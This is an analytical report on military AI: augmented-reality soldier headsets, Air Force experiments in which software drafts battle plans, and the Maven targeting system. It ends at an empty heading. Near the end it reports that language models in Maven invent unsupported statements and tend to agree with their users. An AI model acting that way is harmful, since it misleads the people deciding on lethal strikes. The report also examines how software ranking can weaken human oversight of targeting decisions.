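Suppose a soldier's headset is marking a doorway 50 metres away. Its compass is off by 2 degrees, its display lags by a twentieth of a second while he turns his head at 100 degrees a second, and it places him five metres to one side of his true position. These errors shift the marker by 2, 5 and about 5.7 degrees respectively. If they all push the same way, the marker appears roughly 11 metres from the doorway, which in a street probably means on the wrong house. For a pilot looking at an aircraft ten kilometres away, the same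 five-metre position error adds only 0.03 degrees. The soldier therefore needs more accuracy than the pilot, and he has to get it from sensors small enough to wear on his head, in darkness and among buildings that block satellite signals. Delay can also make him sick, because what he sees no longer matches the movement his inner ear senses.

The field of view, the angle the display covers, is another compromise. A person can see nearly 200 degrees from side to side. The Army planned to cut its headset's field of view from 80 degrees to 70, according to Janes, and a later version had 60, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Army's Integrated Visual Augmentation System (IVAS)* (2025). At 50 metres, an 80-degree display covers a strip 84 metres wide and a 60-degree display one of 58 metres. A narrower display can be smaller, or sharper for the same number of pixels, but the wearer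 has to turn his head more often to find things.

Display brightness is a problem by day and by night. A see-through display can only add light to a scene, so a marker that looks solid at dusk may almost vanish against a sunlit wall. At night, a bright display spoils the wearer's night vision and may give away his position.

Unlike a fighter pilot, whose aircraft generates its own electricity and carries most of its own sensors, an infantryman has to wear batteries and gets much of his information about the battlefield by radio from other people and drones. Army researchers were still trying to reduce the weight of those batteries in May 2026, when they demonstrated a wearable generator (Lafontaine, 2026, *Army energizes wearable power systems research for improved Soldier tactical power*).

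### Microsoft's headset

The Army called its headset the Integrated Visual Augmentation System (IVAS). It had a see-through display on the helmet, thermal and low-light cameras, a compass, a body-worn computer, a radio and three batteries. The radio let soldiers in a company share data. A short-range wireless link sent the image from a rifle's sight to the display, so a soldier could aim without looking through the sight. The Army also wanted soldiers to use the headset to rehearse missions against simulated enemies.

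Microsoft based IVAS on its commercial HoloLens headset and began development in November 2018. The Congressional Research Service dates an agreement worth up to $22 billion over ten years to that month, whereas MeriTalk reports a contract with a ceiling of $21.88 billion in March 2021. The U.S. Army's *IVAS' Campaign of Learning Ensures Development, Production and Fielding Remain on Track* supports the later date for the production contract. Both figures are upper limits, and GAO's estimate of the programme's cost, $1.8 billion, is less than a tenth of either.

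In the early prototypes, the software sometimes crashed and humidity caused problems with one component. In January 2022 the Pentagon's testers wrote that IVAS "has not yet demonstrated the capability to serve as a fighting goggle", according to Bloomberg Law's *Microsoft $22 Billion Army Goggles Still Aren't Combat-Ready* (2022). The Army had been surveying soldiers throughout, but the Pentagon inspector general's *Audit of the Army's Integrated Visual Augmentation System* (2022) found that officials had never defined how much acceptance by soldiers would be enough. The headset therefore could not fail on the basis of survey results, however bad they were.

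### The test at Fort Bragg

The most informative public test took place at Fort Bragg, North Carolina, in May and June 2022. The Pentagon's operational test office, DOT&E, described it in its annual report entry *Integrated Visual Augmentation System (IVAS)*. Soldiers carried out two 72-hour company missions with IVAS 1.0 and one with their existing equipment, which included night-vision goggles and Nett Warrior, a phone-based map and messaging device. They also fired on three live ranges (alone, in pairs and as squads), by day and by night, with both sets of equipment.

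The company accomplished its missions more successfully with the old equipment than with IVAS. In pairs on the range, soldiers wearing IVAS hit fewer targets and took longer to engage them. They complained of poor vision in low light, difficulty shooting, limited peripheral vision and trouble telling friend from foe.

More than half of the soldiers also reported at least one physical symptom, such as dizziness, eyestrain, nausea or tunnel vision. More than 80 percent of those who felt discomfort had symptoms in less than three hours, according to Stars and Stripes (2022). If these are the same soldiers who reported symptoms, more than 40 percent of all wearers felt unwell within three hours, on missions that lasted three days. A soldier who takes off the headset because of a headache loses the map, the markers and the night vision.

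These results are strong evidence against the claim that IVAS 1.0 made infantry faster, but weaker evidence about AR in general. DOT&E published no hit rates or engagement times, so the size of the difference is not public, and with only three missions, luck could have mattered. In its report the following year, DOT&E said it could not determine whether IVAS 1.0 was effective in operations, because the tested headset did not represent the version that the Army would mass-produce. The test also compared whole sets of equipment, so poor cameras and an awkward fit could explain slow shooting even if the markers were helpful. Some of the existing goggles may have had AR features too. *Twenty-Six Defense unveils new soldier-worn tech* (Terrill, 2026) reports the maker's claim that one current model augments the wearer's view and helps him acquire targets rapidly.

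### Ten thousand headsets in storage

The Army nevertheless began accepting 5,000 of the 1.0 headsets in 2022, and that December ordered 5,000 of version 1.1, which had a better low-light sensor. It did no operational testing of 1.1. In 2026 GAO reported that soldiers had found the headsets difficult to wear and no better than their existing equipment. Officials had collected plenty of feedback from soldiers, but GAO found that they had not put enough of it into the design.

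Version 1.2 was supposed to solve the remaining problems. According to DOT&E, two infantry squads tried it at Joint Base Lewis-McChord in August 2024 so the programme's managers could see whether it worked with the soldiers' weapons, how well its sensors performed and whether its network could support robots. The trial was internal, and a more realistic assessment was due in April 2025.

In April 2025 the Army approved the transfer of Microsoft's contract to Anduril, a defence technology company, and cancelled that assessment. According to DOT&E, the Army does not intend to test, produce or field any version of IVAS again.

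Accounts still differ somewhat on how good version 1.2 was. GAO reported that it had not adequately fixed the poor low-light performance or the weight on the helmet. An Army spokeswoman, Ellen Lovett, said that 1.2 had improved the low-light sensor and reliability "sufficiently" but was unaffordable to produce at scale, according to Task & Purpose's *The Army bought 10,000 IVAS headsets. Soldiers won't use them*. The cancelled assessment was the obvious way to settle the disagreement about performance. Lovett's argument about cost is easy to believe. The Army had asked for $255 million to buy 3,162 of the 1.2 displays, or about $81,000 each. At that price, equipping the 100,000 soldiers in the original plan would have cost about $8 billion.

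Carmen Malone, an assistant inspector general, blamed changing requirements for leading the IVAS programme to adopt immature technology. According to Task & Purpose, she told a House hearing in June 2026 that shifting or over-ambitious requirements lead programmes to attempt systems they cannot yet build. TALOS had the same problem, although SOCOM stopped before buying thousands of suits.

### Soldier Borne Mission Command

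The Army renamed the next version of its headset Soldier Borne Mission Command (SBMC) and opened it to competition. In September 2025, Anduril won $159 million and the start-up Rivet won $195 million to build prototypes, according to DefenseScoop's *Army awards more than $350M in contracts for Soldier Borne Mission Command*. Elbit America, whose parent company is Israeli, joined them in March 2026 with a $120.5 million award (Taylor, 2026, *Soldier Borne Mission Command system to be developed for U.S. Army*). The company, now called Twenty-Six Defense, says it does the sensor fusion in the F-35's helmet, which links it directly to Work's example (ASDNews, 2026, *Elbit America Awarded US Army Contract*).

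The Army describes SBMC as a "fight first" system, with training as an extra benefit. According to Halldale's *The Week that SBMC Industry Teams Began Forming Up*, one set of contracts covers the displays and wearable computers, and a related effort, SBMC-Architecture, provides the open software that connects them. This split should let the Army replace one part without discarding the rest, which it could not do with IVAS. GAO said that components from the first two IVAS versions would not be reusable.

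AI has a larger part in the new plan. Anduril's software, Lattice, is meant to "detect, track, and classify every object of interest" near the wearer. In the intended sequence, a drone's camera picks up a person behind a wall, software classifies that person as a possible enemy, and a marker showing the position appears in the headset of every soldier nearby over the network. Anduril's founder, Palmer Luckey, told DefenseScoop that the headset should also show friendly troops and safe routes, and let soldiers control drones and loitering munitions, which circle over an area before they strike. The soldier still decides whether to shoot, so he is in the loop by the usual definition, but software has already chosen which people to mark and how to classify them.

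Anduril has moved the battery of its EagleEye headset from the helmet to the chest plate to spare the wearer's neck, and says it drew on 260,000 hours of soldiers' input to IVAS, according to Army Times' *US Army will mothball 10,000 sets of clunky IVAS goggles, report reveals* (2026). The company also promises "superhuman perception and decision-making capabilities", similar to what SOCOM had hoped for from TALOS.

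In early August 2026, soldiers from the 75th Ranger Regiment tried Anduril's first SBMC prototypes near Seattle. Each had display glasses, made with Meta and Oakley, and a bar of night-vision and thermal sensors that folded down over the glasses after dark. Quay Barnett, who runs Anduril's soldier equipment business, said this arrangement had been useful for checking the system but was not "the right solution for nighttime use", according to DefenseScoop's *Anduril redesigns tech for Army's Soldier Borne Mission Command program*. The next design puts a digital night-vision screen closer to the eye. Defense Daily's *Anduril Details Upgraded Tech For SBMC Phase 2* reports that the new design widens the horizontal field of view by almost 70 percent and that testing will begin in early 2027. Anduril plans to deliver 170 prototypes of the new design.

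Soldiers also used leftover IVAS 1.2 headsets as stand-ins for SBMC on patrols along the Mexican border and in a Louisiana exercise in August 2025, which Montanaro (2025) photographed in *Soldier Borne Mission Command Surrogate System C1M1 2025*. Elbit America said it would test its own prototypes in 2026, according to Defense Daily's *Army Taps Elbit America To Join SBMC Development Effort*. L3Harris planned to show a night-vision goggle running Lattice at an Army exercise that summer, Munoz reported in *L3Harris, Anduril to unveil SBMC prototype at Project Convergence*. No hit rates, engagement times or sickness figures from any SBMC trial were public by October 2026. Anduril was still waiting for the Army's permission to quote the Rangers.

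### Faster decisions and divided attention

The companies' main argument for the headset is speed. Erik Fox, an Elbit America manager, said that SBMC "changes the speed of decision-making" and lets soldiers "think and react faster", according to MilitaryLeak's *Elbit America Awarded US Army Contract to Develop Soldier Borne Mission Command* (2026). The reasoning is plausible. Suppose a drone has found a gunman in a house. Without a headset, a soldier looks down at the phone on his chest, finds the symbol on the map, works out which house it refers to, looks up and searches for the right window. A headset shows him a marker on the window itself. This shortens the observe and orient steps of the OODA loop and lets him keep his eyes on the street and his hands on his rifle.

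A marker on the headset's display saves time only if it is correct and the soldier can still see and shoot well. At Fort Bragg, soldiers lost more time in other ways than the markers may have saved.

A display in front of the eyes mainly saves the soldier from moving his eyes. He still has to divide his attention, although Elbit America says a single display will reduce the need to shift it between devices. A person concentrating on a marker can look straight through it at the street and miss what is happening there. The greatest danger is whatever the software has not marked. A soldier whose headset highlights two windows will probably watch those two and could miss a gunman at a third. The Fort Bragg soldiers' complaints of tunnel vision and limited peripheral vision are consistent with this, but the narrow display could equally have caused them, and DOT&E's public summary does not separate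 the two causes.

Too many markers can also overload a soldier. A company of more than a hundred soldiers, with drones, can produce far more markers than one person can read while moving under fire, even if each is useful by itself. The Congressional Research Service lists "cognitive overload" among the possible drawbacks that Congress might ask auditors to examine.

Anduril responds by showing less by default. Barnett said that a short press of a control brings up a quick summary, a longer press brings up more detail, and letting go clears the view. He also said that some functions that used to take 21 button clicks now take two. These changes sound sensible and save time in reaching information, but someone still has to choose what goes into the quick summary. If software makes the selection, it can leave out an important item without the soldier knowing the item existed. Twenty-Six Defense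 says its new headset, Primex, lets soldiers "maintain awareness without distraction or cognitive overload", but Terrill's report of the launch includes no test of the claim.

Luckey was more confident about sickness. He told DefenseScoop that he was "the world's best head-mounted display designer" and that nobody was getting sick in EagleEye hardware, except perhaps in something like a roller-coaster simulation. He has relevant experience as the founder of the headset company Oculus, and his explanation of the mismatch between eye and inner ear is standard. However, people usually use consumer headsets indoors and can stop when they like, while a soldier may have to run, climb and ride in vehicles with a headset on for three days.

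### False markers

AR displays a computer's guess as if it were an object in the world. A soldier who hears "possible enemy, second floor" on the radio knows that the report is uncertain, but a solid red marker on a window does not show uncertainty unless a designer adds that information. Without it, soldiers are more prone to automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking.

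Even a fairly accurate classifier tends to produce mostly false markers when enemy fighters are a small minority of the people it scans. In a hypothetical example, a unit's sensors pick up 1,000 people in a town, 10 of whom are enemy fighters. The software correctly marks nine of the ten and wrongly marks 2 percent of the other 990. Soldiers then see nine correct markers and about 20 false ones, so more than two-thirds of the people marked as enemies are not enemies. Designers could make uncertain markers faint or dashed, but that would give soldiers one more thing to interpret.

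Luckey's strongest example of a benefit is marking friendly troops, to make sure "you're not shooting at your own people". This is an easier task, because a soldier's own equipment can transmit his position and no software has to guess who he is. But it depends on everyone understanding that an unmarked person is not necessarily an enemy, because civilians carry no transmitter and a friendly soldier whose radio has failed disappears from the display.

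An enemy might also create false markers deliberately. The Congressional Research Service warns that someone who gained control of IVAS could make it misidentify people and vehicles, leading soldiers to shoot at their own side or at civilians. The intruder might also learn where American troops are.

### When the network fails

A headset without a link to other soldiers and drones can show only what its own sensors detect, so an enemy has a strong reason to cut the link. DOT&E found that IVAS 1.0 had weaknesses against cyber attack and electronic warfare, but the details are in a classified annex. Even a working radio is a risk, because an enemy can locate the source of its transmissions and shell it, as in Work's example from eastern Ukraine.

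Interrupted data can be more misleading than no data. If a friendly squad loses its data connection while walking at 1.5 metres a second, its marker will be up to 180 metres from its true position after two minutes. The display could fade old markers or show their age. That would make clear that the positions may be out of date, but it would leave the soldier with less information, and he may no longer be in the habit of keeping track of the other squad himself.

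Suppliers have responded with mesh networks, in which each radio can pass on messages for the others. Defense Advancement's *DTC Joins Anduril, Kägwerks to Deliver MANET Waveform for Soldier Mission Command* describes such a network, together with computers that soldiers wear. If jamming or damage removes one radio, messages can take another route, and software on the soldier's own computer can keep working when no message gets through. This design copes well with the loss of a single relay but less well with jamming that covers a whole area, and it does not stop an enemy from locating the transmitters.

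Many of these difficulties are much smaller away from combat. Graham Markiewicz, a former infantry officer, argued in an Army journal that the headset's best use was in maintenance, training and inventories, where it could guide an inexperienced mechanic through a repair (Markiewicz (2026), in *IVAS*). He noted that companies already do similar work on the complicated wiring of the V-22 Osprey aircraft. He gave no trial results for IVAS in such a role, so his case still rests on plausibility. But a mechanic works near a charger, on an object that stays still and without radio jamming, and has time to take off the headset and check if a marker looks wrong.

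## AI that drafts battle plans in the Air Force's DASH experiments

Software that marks a window for a soldier leaves him to decide what to do about it. The US Air Force has been testing software that also proposes what to do, a kind of help that Robert Work had called human-machine collaboration. In 2025 it ran three experiments called Decision Advantage Sprints for Human-Machine Teaming (DASH), in which programs drafted options for a simulated air war and battle staff either used the programs or competed against them.

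### What a battle manager decides

An air battle manager directs aircraft during a fight, usually from a screen on the ground or in a control aircraft. For each order, such as destroying a missile launcher, the manager has to find something that can carry it out in time. Captain Steven Mohan, a battle manager, explained in DefenseScoop's *AI tools accelerated battle management decisions during latest Air Force DASH wargame* that a harder task may need one weapon on one aircraft, another weapon on a second, an intelligence aircraft in support and a data link.

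The Air Force has divided this work into small decisions so that companies can write software for one at a time. Its 2022 Transformational Model breaks command and control into 52 decisions, 13 of them in battle management, according to DefenseScoop's *Air Force putting AI-based model for battle management decisions through its paces*. The 2025 sprints covered three decisions, each feeding into the next. A battle manager first works out which actions towards an object are possible and permitted, such as striking a ship or refuelling a friendly aircraft. The manager then matches the action with an "effector", the Air Force's word for whatever produces the effect, such as a missile, a jammer or a cyber attack, and finally builds a course of action around that choice.

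Air Force Research Laboratory's *Request for Information (RFI) for DAF Generate Battle COAs Sprint Week* (2024), a notice for an earlier sprint, gives the most exact public definition of such a plan. A course of action starts with the main effect and whoever will produce it. It then adds the supporting actions, links everything into a "web of events", and ends with where each participant will be afterwards. It may offer several paths, each with an estimate of its usefulness, cost and risk. For an attack on a ship, the plan might have two fighters take off at 09:00 and refuel at 09:40. Another aircraft would start jamming at 10:15, and the fighters would launch their missiles at 10:20, then land at a second base because the first is too far away.

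### How software builds a plan

The Air Force kept the companies' names secret and has published little about their algorithms. Planning programs generally combine a search with a set of rules. If 10 aircraft could attack the ship, each with a choice of 4 weapons, 5 routes and 6 departure times, there are 1,200 combinations. If the attack also needs one of 5 jamming aircraft and one of 4 tankers, there are 24,000. A person considers a handful, mostly ones that resemble plans she has used before. A program can test them all, or save time by ruling out whole groups at once. For example, if an aircraft cannot reach the ship by any route, the program can skip every combination that uses that aircraft to attack.

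The program tests each combination against constraints. The fuel has to cover the round trip and a reserve, so a fighter with a range of 1,800 kilometres cannot attack a ship 1,000 kilometres away and return unless a tanker is free to meet it. The fighter has to arrive while the ship is still within reach. Its weapon needs enough range and a seeker (the sensor that guides the weapon) that works in that day's weather. Its route has to avoid enemy air defences, or pass them while the jammer interferes with their radars.

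The program then ranks whatever is left, with a score such as:

score = (chance of success × value of the target) − (chance of loss × value of the aircraft) − other costs

The best plan for each target may not be best for the whole battle, because two plans may need the same tanker. The software therefore also has to compare sets of plans, and the number of combinations grows very quickly.

### The three sprints of 2025

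The first sprint took place in Las Vegas in April 2025. Four companies and a team of military programmers worked with American and Canadian battle managers on finding possible actions. The battle managers ran a combat scenario with their usual tools, and later a similar one with software that the programmers had written in the meantime. *Air Force DASH sprint pioneers human-machine teaming for faster battle management decisions* (Henley, 2025), an official account by an Air Force public affairs writer, reports that the team's average decision time fell seven-fold. The software responded to more than twice as many problems as people alone and produced three times as many valid solutions, with errors "on par" with theirs. Because the run with software came second, practice may explain some of the seven-fold gain, but probably not most of it.

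The Air Force Research Laboratory's *Request for Information (RFI) for Transformational Model* (2025) had listed what the Air Force wanted to learn: how many opportunities for a decision the human-machine team noticed or missed, how fast and accurate the team was, and how confident the operator was in the result. Most of these measures are of people and software working together, but the best-known results of the next two sprints are for the software alone.

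DASH 2, held in July, focused on matching effectors to targets. Six companies and a military team wrote programs that read each tasking and gave the battle manager a ranked list of weapons, often with reasons. Henley (2025) reported in *Air Force Experiments With AI, Boosts Battle Management Speed, Accuracy* that the programs made recommendations in under ten seconds and produced 30 times more options than human-only teams. Two companies' programs each generated more than 6,000 solutions to roughly 20 problems in an hour. The programs were again about as accurate as people. One program's recommendations were valid about 70 percent of the time, and officials said that a single correction would have raised this to over 90 percent.

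DASH 3 followed in September and covered whole courses of action. Six companies and a military team again took part, with American, Canadian and British operators. The problems included planning an airstrike, moving aircraft from a damaged base, investigating a strange radio signal and protecting a disabled Navy ship. According to Henley, in *Human-machine teaming in battle management*, the programs produced plans in under a minute, and 97 percent of the best program's plans were "viable and tactically valid". People typically took about 19 minutes, and only 48 percent of their options met the same standard.

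### Plans that would not have worked

Major General Robert Claude, the Space Force's representative on the team that led the sprints, gave reporters a more cautious account of DASH 2. He said the software produced ten courses of action in about eight seconds, while people produced three in about 16 minutes, but the software's plans "weren't necessarily completely viable". Breaking Defense's *Air Force AI writes battle plans faster than humans can* (2025) describes the errors as subtle. In The War Zone's *Air Force AI Targeting Tests Show Promise, Despite Hallucinations*, Claude gave the example of a plan to use an infrared-guided weapon in cloudy weather. He blamed the two-week schedule, which left no time to build in "the checks and balances".

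This does not contradict the official claim that the software was as accurate as people, because people also make bad plans. But the official account of DASH 2 gives no error rate for people, so "on par" could mean that both were good or both were poor. Search software like this applies only the constraints people give it, so it tends to fail when one is missing, as in the cloud example. Without a rule about cloud, every plan with an infrared weapon passes the weather test, and the same mistake can appear in hundreds of plans. That would fit the large gain that officials expected from a single correction.

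The speed figures are also inconsistent. Claude's timings imply that the software was 120 times faster than people overall, or 400 times faster per plan. Colonel John Ohlund, who directs the team, told DefenseScoop that it was sixteen times faster, and an airman there said the unaided process took about 10 minutes, not 16. At Claude's rate, people would produce about 11 plans an hour, and 6,000 is more than 500 times that, far above the official "30 times". The officials may have averaged over different programs or counted different things as a solution. The software certainly drafted plans much faster than people did, but none of these multiples is exact.

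### How far to trust the 97 percent

The DASH 3 result compares the best of several programs, at 97 percent, with typical people, at 48 percent. Luck alone is unlikely to explain so wide a gap, but the public figures omit the scores of the average program, the worst program and the best human crew. The best program's score is relevant because a buyer would choose that program, but the Air Force would have to test it again on new problems to be sure of the score.

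Ohlund himself gave several reasons for caution in Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in 'battle management' experiment*. Most of the operators had trained for air operations, but the Air Force deliberately gave them problems that also involved ships, satellites and electronic warfare. One operator was an enlisted airman with two years' training and no experience of electronic warfare. Ohlund also said that "the computer does not forget", while people under pressure the organisers had deliberately created forgot parts of the roughly 20 pages of guidance and data everyone had received before the test.

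The company behind the best program had also prepared carefully, putting all the data into a common format, adjusting the spreadsheets and translating the written guidance into a form its software could use. The "under a minute" figure excludes the time this took. In a war, new data would keep arriving in awkward formats, and some tools failed to recognise a particular message during DASH 2.

The organisers had good reasons for most of these choices. A war with China or Russia would involve unfamiliar problems and tired people, and software that performs better under those conditions would be valuable. The result is fairly good evidence that a well-prepared program can beat people at unfamiliar, data-heavy problems under time pressure. It is much weaker evidence that a program can beat an experienced crew at planning an ordinary airstrike, because the Air Force has not published separate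 scores for the routine problems.

A more serious gap is that the simulation could not fully represent weather. The organisers introduced it by hand, for example by announcing that an airfield had closed. Claude's example of a bad plan from DASH 2 involved weather. It is unclear whether the best program had learned to handle cloud or was tested against too little of it.

The meaning of "viable" is uncertain too. Neither Henley nor Breaking Defense reports who judged the plans, what standard they applied or whether the judges knew which plans came from a machine. If the judges used a checklist that the companies had seen, a program could score well by satisfying it, and a person's sensible but unusual plan might fail.

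Even if the 97 percent figure is reliable, it applies to only one of the 13 battle-management decisions. If all 13 had that success rate, errors were independent and nobody caught them, only 67 percent of the final results would be sound. Ohlund said none of the tools was ready for operational use.

### People working with the software

The operators in DASH 3 treated the software's plans as drafts. First Lieutenant Ashley Nguyen, who was sceptical at first, said that some of the plans were "about 80% solutions" and a good starting point. Someone then has to finish those plans, and the drafting times don't include that work.

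In May 2026 the Air Force held a larger experiment, the Multi-Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming (MASH), which joined the three functions from 2025 into one sequence. *Space Force integrates with Air Force in AI sprint* (Henley, 2026) reports that Captain Adam Sochia, a battle manager, said one tasking had taken his team 50 minutes to an hour a week earlier, and that with the tool they could do five or six. This is one officer's estimate after a week of practice, but like the seven-fold figure from DASH 1, it covers people and software together. Both gains are far smaller than the 120-fold gain in drafting speed that Claude's times imply.

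The difference makes sense if human work now takes up most of the time. Sochia's figures come to about ten minutes per tasking. If the software drafted as quickly as it had in 2025, it took only a few seconds of that, and the team spent the rest reading, choosing, correcting and passing on plans. Making the software ten times faster would then save only a few seconds per tasking.

Ohlund told DefenseScoop in mid-2026 that analysis of the MASH data was still under way, though early trends showed a large gain in speed (*Air Force, Space Force combine multiple AI tools*). A Space Force officer led the crew in another DASH sprint that July. Software measured the runs with and without the companies' tools in real time, but the official account, Henley's *DAF accelerates joint C2 with AI, Space Force integration*, gives no speed or viability figures.

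### The time it takes to check

Claude said that a person would have to check the machine's plans "for the foreseeable future". In DASH 2, the software produced 6,000 solutions to 20 problems in an hour, or about 300 per problem. At ten seconds each, a person would need 50 minutes to check the solutions to one problem and more than 16 hours to check all 6,000. Many of the 300 were presumably small variations on each other, but a reviewer would have to look at them to tell which differences were unimportant.

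The time to reach a decision is roughly:

total time = drafting time + (number of plans checked × time per check)

By Claude's figures, a person who spends one minute checking each of the ten machine plans finishes in about ten minutes, compared with 16 minutes to write three plans by hand. If each check takes more than about 95 seconds, using the machine saves no time. Ten seconds per check is almost certainly too short to find an error like the infrared weapon under cloud, because the reviewer has to know how the weapon finds its target, know the forecast, and connect the two.

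A reviewer can save time by going down the ranked list and stopping at the first viable plan. If 70 percent of the plans are viable, she will check 1.4 of them on average, and if 97 percent are viable, just over one. This is a strong argument for the software, but it depends on her recognising bad plans. If she approves every viable plan but catches only half of the bad ones, more than one in six of the plans she approves would be bad at 70 percent viability, and about one in 65 at 97 percent.

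It also assumes that bad plans are spread evenly through the list, but the ranking can push them toward the top. A program that doesn't account for cloud overestimates how well infrared weapons will work, so it scores plans that use them too highly. Even if 70 percent of all the plans are sound, most of those at the top could be faulty.

### Showing people less

The obvious remedy is to show only the best few plans, but this moves part of the decision into the scoring formula. Suppose plan A has a 90 percent chance of destroying a target and a 5 percent chance of losing a bomber, while plan B has an 80 percent chance of success and a 1 percent chance of loss. If the target is worth 100 points, plan A ranks first when the bomber is worth less than 250 points, and plan B ranks first when it is worth more. Whoever set the bomber's value, perhaps months earlier, has largely decided how much risk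 its crew will take, and a battle manager who sees only the winning plan may never know there was a choice. A commander could set the value before each mission and ask to see plans that differ in risk, but comparing them would take time.

The Air Force has considered showing people more plans instead, in a different form. In its *Request for Proposal (RFP) for Transformational Model* (2025), the Air Force Research Laboratory acknowledged that DASH 3 would generate more plans than people could analyse by hand. It suggested using a hypergraph, a network diagram in which one link can join several things, such as a bomber, its tanker and its jammer. A battle manager could see at a glance, for example, that 200 of 300 plans depend on the same tanker. She could view the whole range of plans this way, but would still have to open individual plans to find a bad detail.

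Showing reasons beside each recommendation also helps, and airmen at DASH 2 said it gave them more confidence. But if a program has no rule about cloud, its reasons will not include cloud, so they can raise confidence in a bad plan as easily as in a good one. Controlled experiments on when people accept a machine's advice are a better guide here than the airmen's impressions. A second program could check every plan against a longer list of rules. This would remove many simple errors and add almost no time, but people would then depend on that list being complete.

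Ohlund has described a larger change, from a person in the loop to a person on it. In SIGNAL Media's *Navigating ‘Human-in-the-Loop’ and ‘Human-on-the-Loop’*, he said that with a person on the loop, the computer would make all the recommendations and do the "triaging, prioritizing and sequencing", and the person would "just make some final decisions". By the usual definitions this person is still in the loop, because nothing happens without her approval, but she no longer controls which problems she sees first. If the software puts a fleeting target at the bottom of her queue, the chance to strike may pass before she reaches it, in which case the software's ranking has in effect ruled out the strike.

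Major General Luke Cropsey, who runs the Air Force's command-and-control programmes, preferred to limit the software to narrow tasks. He argued in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Air Force Grapples with Limitations of AI* that people then have a fairly good intuition of what the answer should look like and can check it. Narrow tasks protect human judgement best, but give up much of what battle managers liked about the tools. The software helped Staff Sergeant Jacob Mucheberger most with the options he was least able to check. He told DefenseScoop that DASH 2 had made him think of satellites and ships where he would normally have sent an aircraft, but that he lacked the training to make full use of them.

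The July 2026 sprint moved further from Cropsey's narrow tasks. Its programs had to weigh trade-offs and predict an enemy's counter-moves, according to a summary of the solicitation by G2Xchange, a contracting news service. Ohlund said the Air Force was turning to ambiguous problems with no perfect answer. Plans for such problems are harder to review. A reviewer can check the forecast and reject a plan that uses an infrared weapon under cloud, but she has no similar way to check a program's prediction of an enemy commander's next move.

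## AI in targeting, from Somalia to Iran

The DASH programs planned attacks in a simulated war. In real wars, American forces had been using AI to help find targets since December 2017. Their main system, Maven, began that year as software for labelling drone video and had more than 100,000 users by September 2026. The US military maintains that commanders always make the final decision, according to GZERO Media's *How the US military uses AI to "find, fix, and finish" targets* (2026). That would put a person in the loop by the usual definitions, but how much control they have depends on how much time they get to decide and how much of the evidence behind a target they can see.

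### From drone video to the Maven Smart System

In 2017 American drones were recording more video than analysts could watch. Newsmax describes operators searching frame by frame for objects that might appear for only a moment. Project Maven used computer vision, software that recognises objects in images, for this search. To train such software, people draw and label boxes around the trucks and people in thousands of examples. The program adjusts itself until its boxes match theirs, and then runs on new footage.

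*Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026), an investigation for Airwars, a group that records civilian harm, reports that Maven's first models learned from thousands of hours of drone footage from Somalia. It draws largely on *Project Maven*, a 2026 book by the Bloomberg reporter Katrina Manson. Bot Mutiny's summary of the investigation, *Project Maven AI Rollout in Somalia Was Followed by a Threefold Rise* (2026), says the early models' detection accuracy in unfamiliar terrain was below 30 percent, and at times below 10. It is unclear what these percentages measure. They could mean that more than seven in ten detections were false, which would waste analysts' time, or that the software missed more than seven in ten vehicles, which analysts might then never know about.

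The programme's founders wanted better intelligence mainly so that fewer soldiers would die. Inside Story's review of Manson's book notes that they seem to have given little attention to civilian casualties.

Google was Project Maven's first AI contractor. More than 3,000 of its employees signed a letter of protest in 2018, and the company let the contract expire. Palantir, a data-analysis company, took over the central role and built the Maven Smart System, which shows video, radar, satellite images and written intelligence on one screen. The system now takes in more than 179 data feeds, according to GZERO Media. The Pentagon's AI chief said that Maven had replaced "six, eight, ten" older systems (Croxton, 2026, *Maven is becoming the Pentagon’s everything app*).

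The US military rarely discloses which strikes involved AI. In February 2024 Schuyler Moore, then chief technology officer of US Central Command (CENTCOM), which runs American operations in the Middle East, said that Maven had helped to identify targets in that month's strikes on Iraq and Syria. Newswav's *AI, a dead student, and US airstrikes* calls this probably the first such public statement about individual strikes. In March 2026 Deputy Defense Secretary Steve Feinberg ordered officials to make Maven a programme of record, which gives it a lasting place in the budget.

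### One target, step by step

Suppose a truck carrying a missile launcher leaves a shed at the edge of a town. Procedures differ between commands, but a typical sequence runs as follows.

1. Data feeds. Drones, satellites, radars and radio intercepts collect the data, and the software puts it all on one map. People decide where to send most of the sensors.
2. Detection. Computer vision scans an image, draws a box around the truck and attaches a label, often with a confidence score.
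3. A person's check. An analyst accepts or rejects the box. She also has to work out what the label leaves open, such as whose truck it is, who is standing near it and how old the image is.
4. Pairing with a weapon. The software compares the aircraft, missiles and guns within reach and lists the options, much as the programs in DASH 2 did. A person chooses one.
5. Legal review. A military lawyer advises whether the truck is a lawful target and whether the expected harm to civilians would be excessive compared with the military gain. Software can estimate the blast area, but weighing a launcher against a family next door takes human judgement.
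6. Approval. A commander orders the strike or refuses it. The rules for each war set how senior that commander must be.
7. Strike. A crew launches the weapon, and a computer on board steers it. After launch there may be no way to call it back.
8. Damage assessment. Sensors take new images, and software can highlight what has changed. An analyst judges whether the launcher is destroyed and whether anyone else was hurt.

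Maven saves the most time in gathering data, detecting objects and listing weapons. A mistake in these steps can pass through the later ones if the people working on them look at the same screen and assume someone else has checked it.

A strike near the Syrian village of Barisha in October 2019 shows that a system can correctly detect a vehicle without establishing whether the people in it are a threat. American special forces were raiding the compound of Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi, the leader of Islamic State. Shabibi writes that Maven detected a vehicle that human observers had missed, and that the ground commander called in an attack. A farm worker named Barakat lost his right arm, and his two friends died. He told the broadcaster NPR that they had been driving home from work at an olive press. The military rejected his claim and never released the results of a second review.

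If Barakat's account is true, the software correctly detected a vehicle on the road, and the fatal mistake was about who was in it. Higher detection accuracy would not have prevented that mistake, and the three men would probably have been safer if Maven had missed their vehicle too.

### What language models added

Language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots, let people question Maven in ordinary English. An officer could ask for every launcher seen near a certain road since Tuesday, for example, without knowing how to search a database. According to Newsmax, this opened the system to a far wider range of users. The models also increased the number of targets Maven could process, from about 1,000 a day to 5,000, according to GZERO Media. Neither figure comes with a definition of "process", which could mean anything from sorting a detection to preparing a complete strike proposal.

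Language models also make errors that can be harder to check than those of image-recognition systems. If an image-recognition system draws a box around the wrong object, an analyst can check the box against the image. But a language model summarising forty intelligence reports can write a fluent sentence that none of them supports, and she would have to open the reports to find out, which is the work the summary was meant to save. GZERO Media reports that the military knows that the models invent statements and tend to agree with their users, but does not yet have sufficient fixes.

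### Claims of speed

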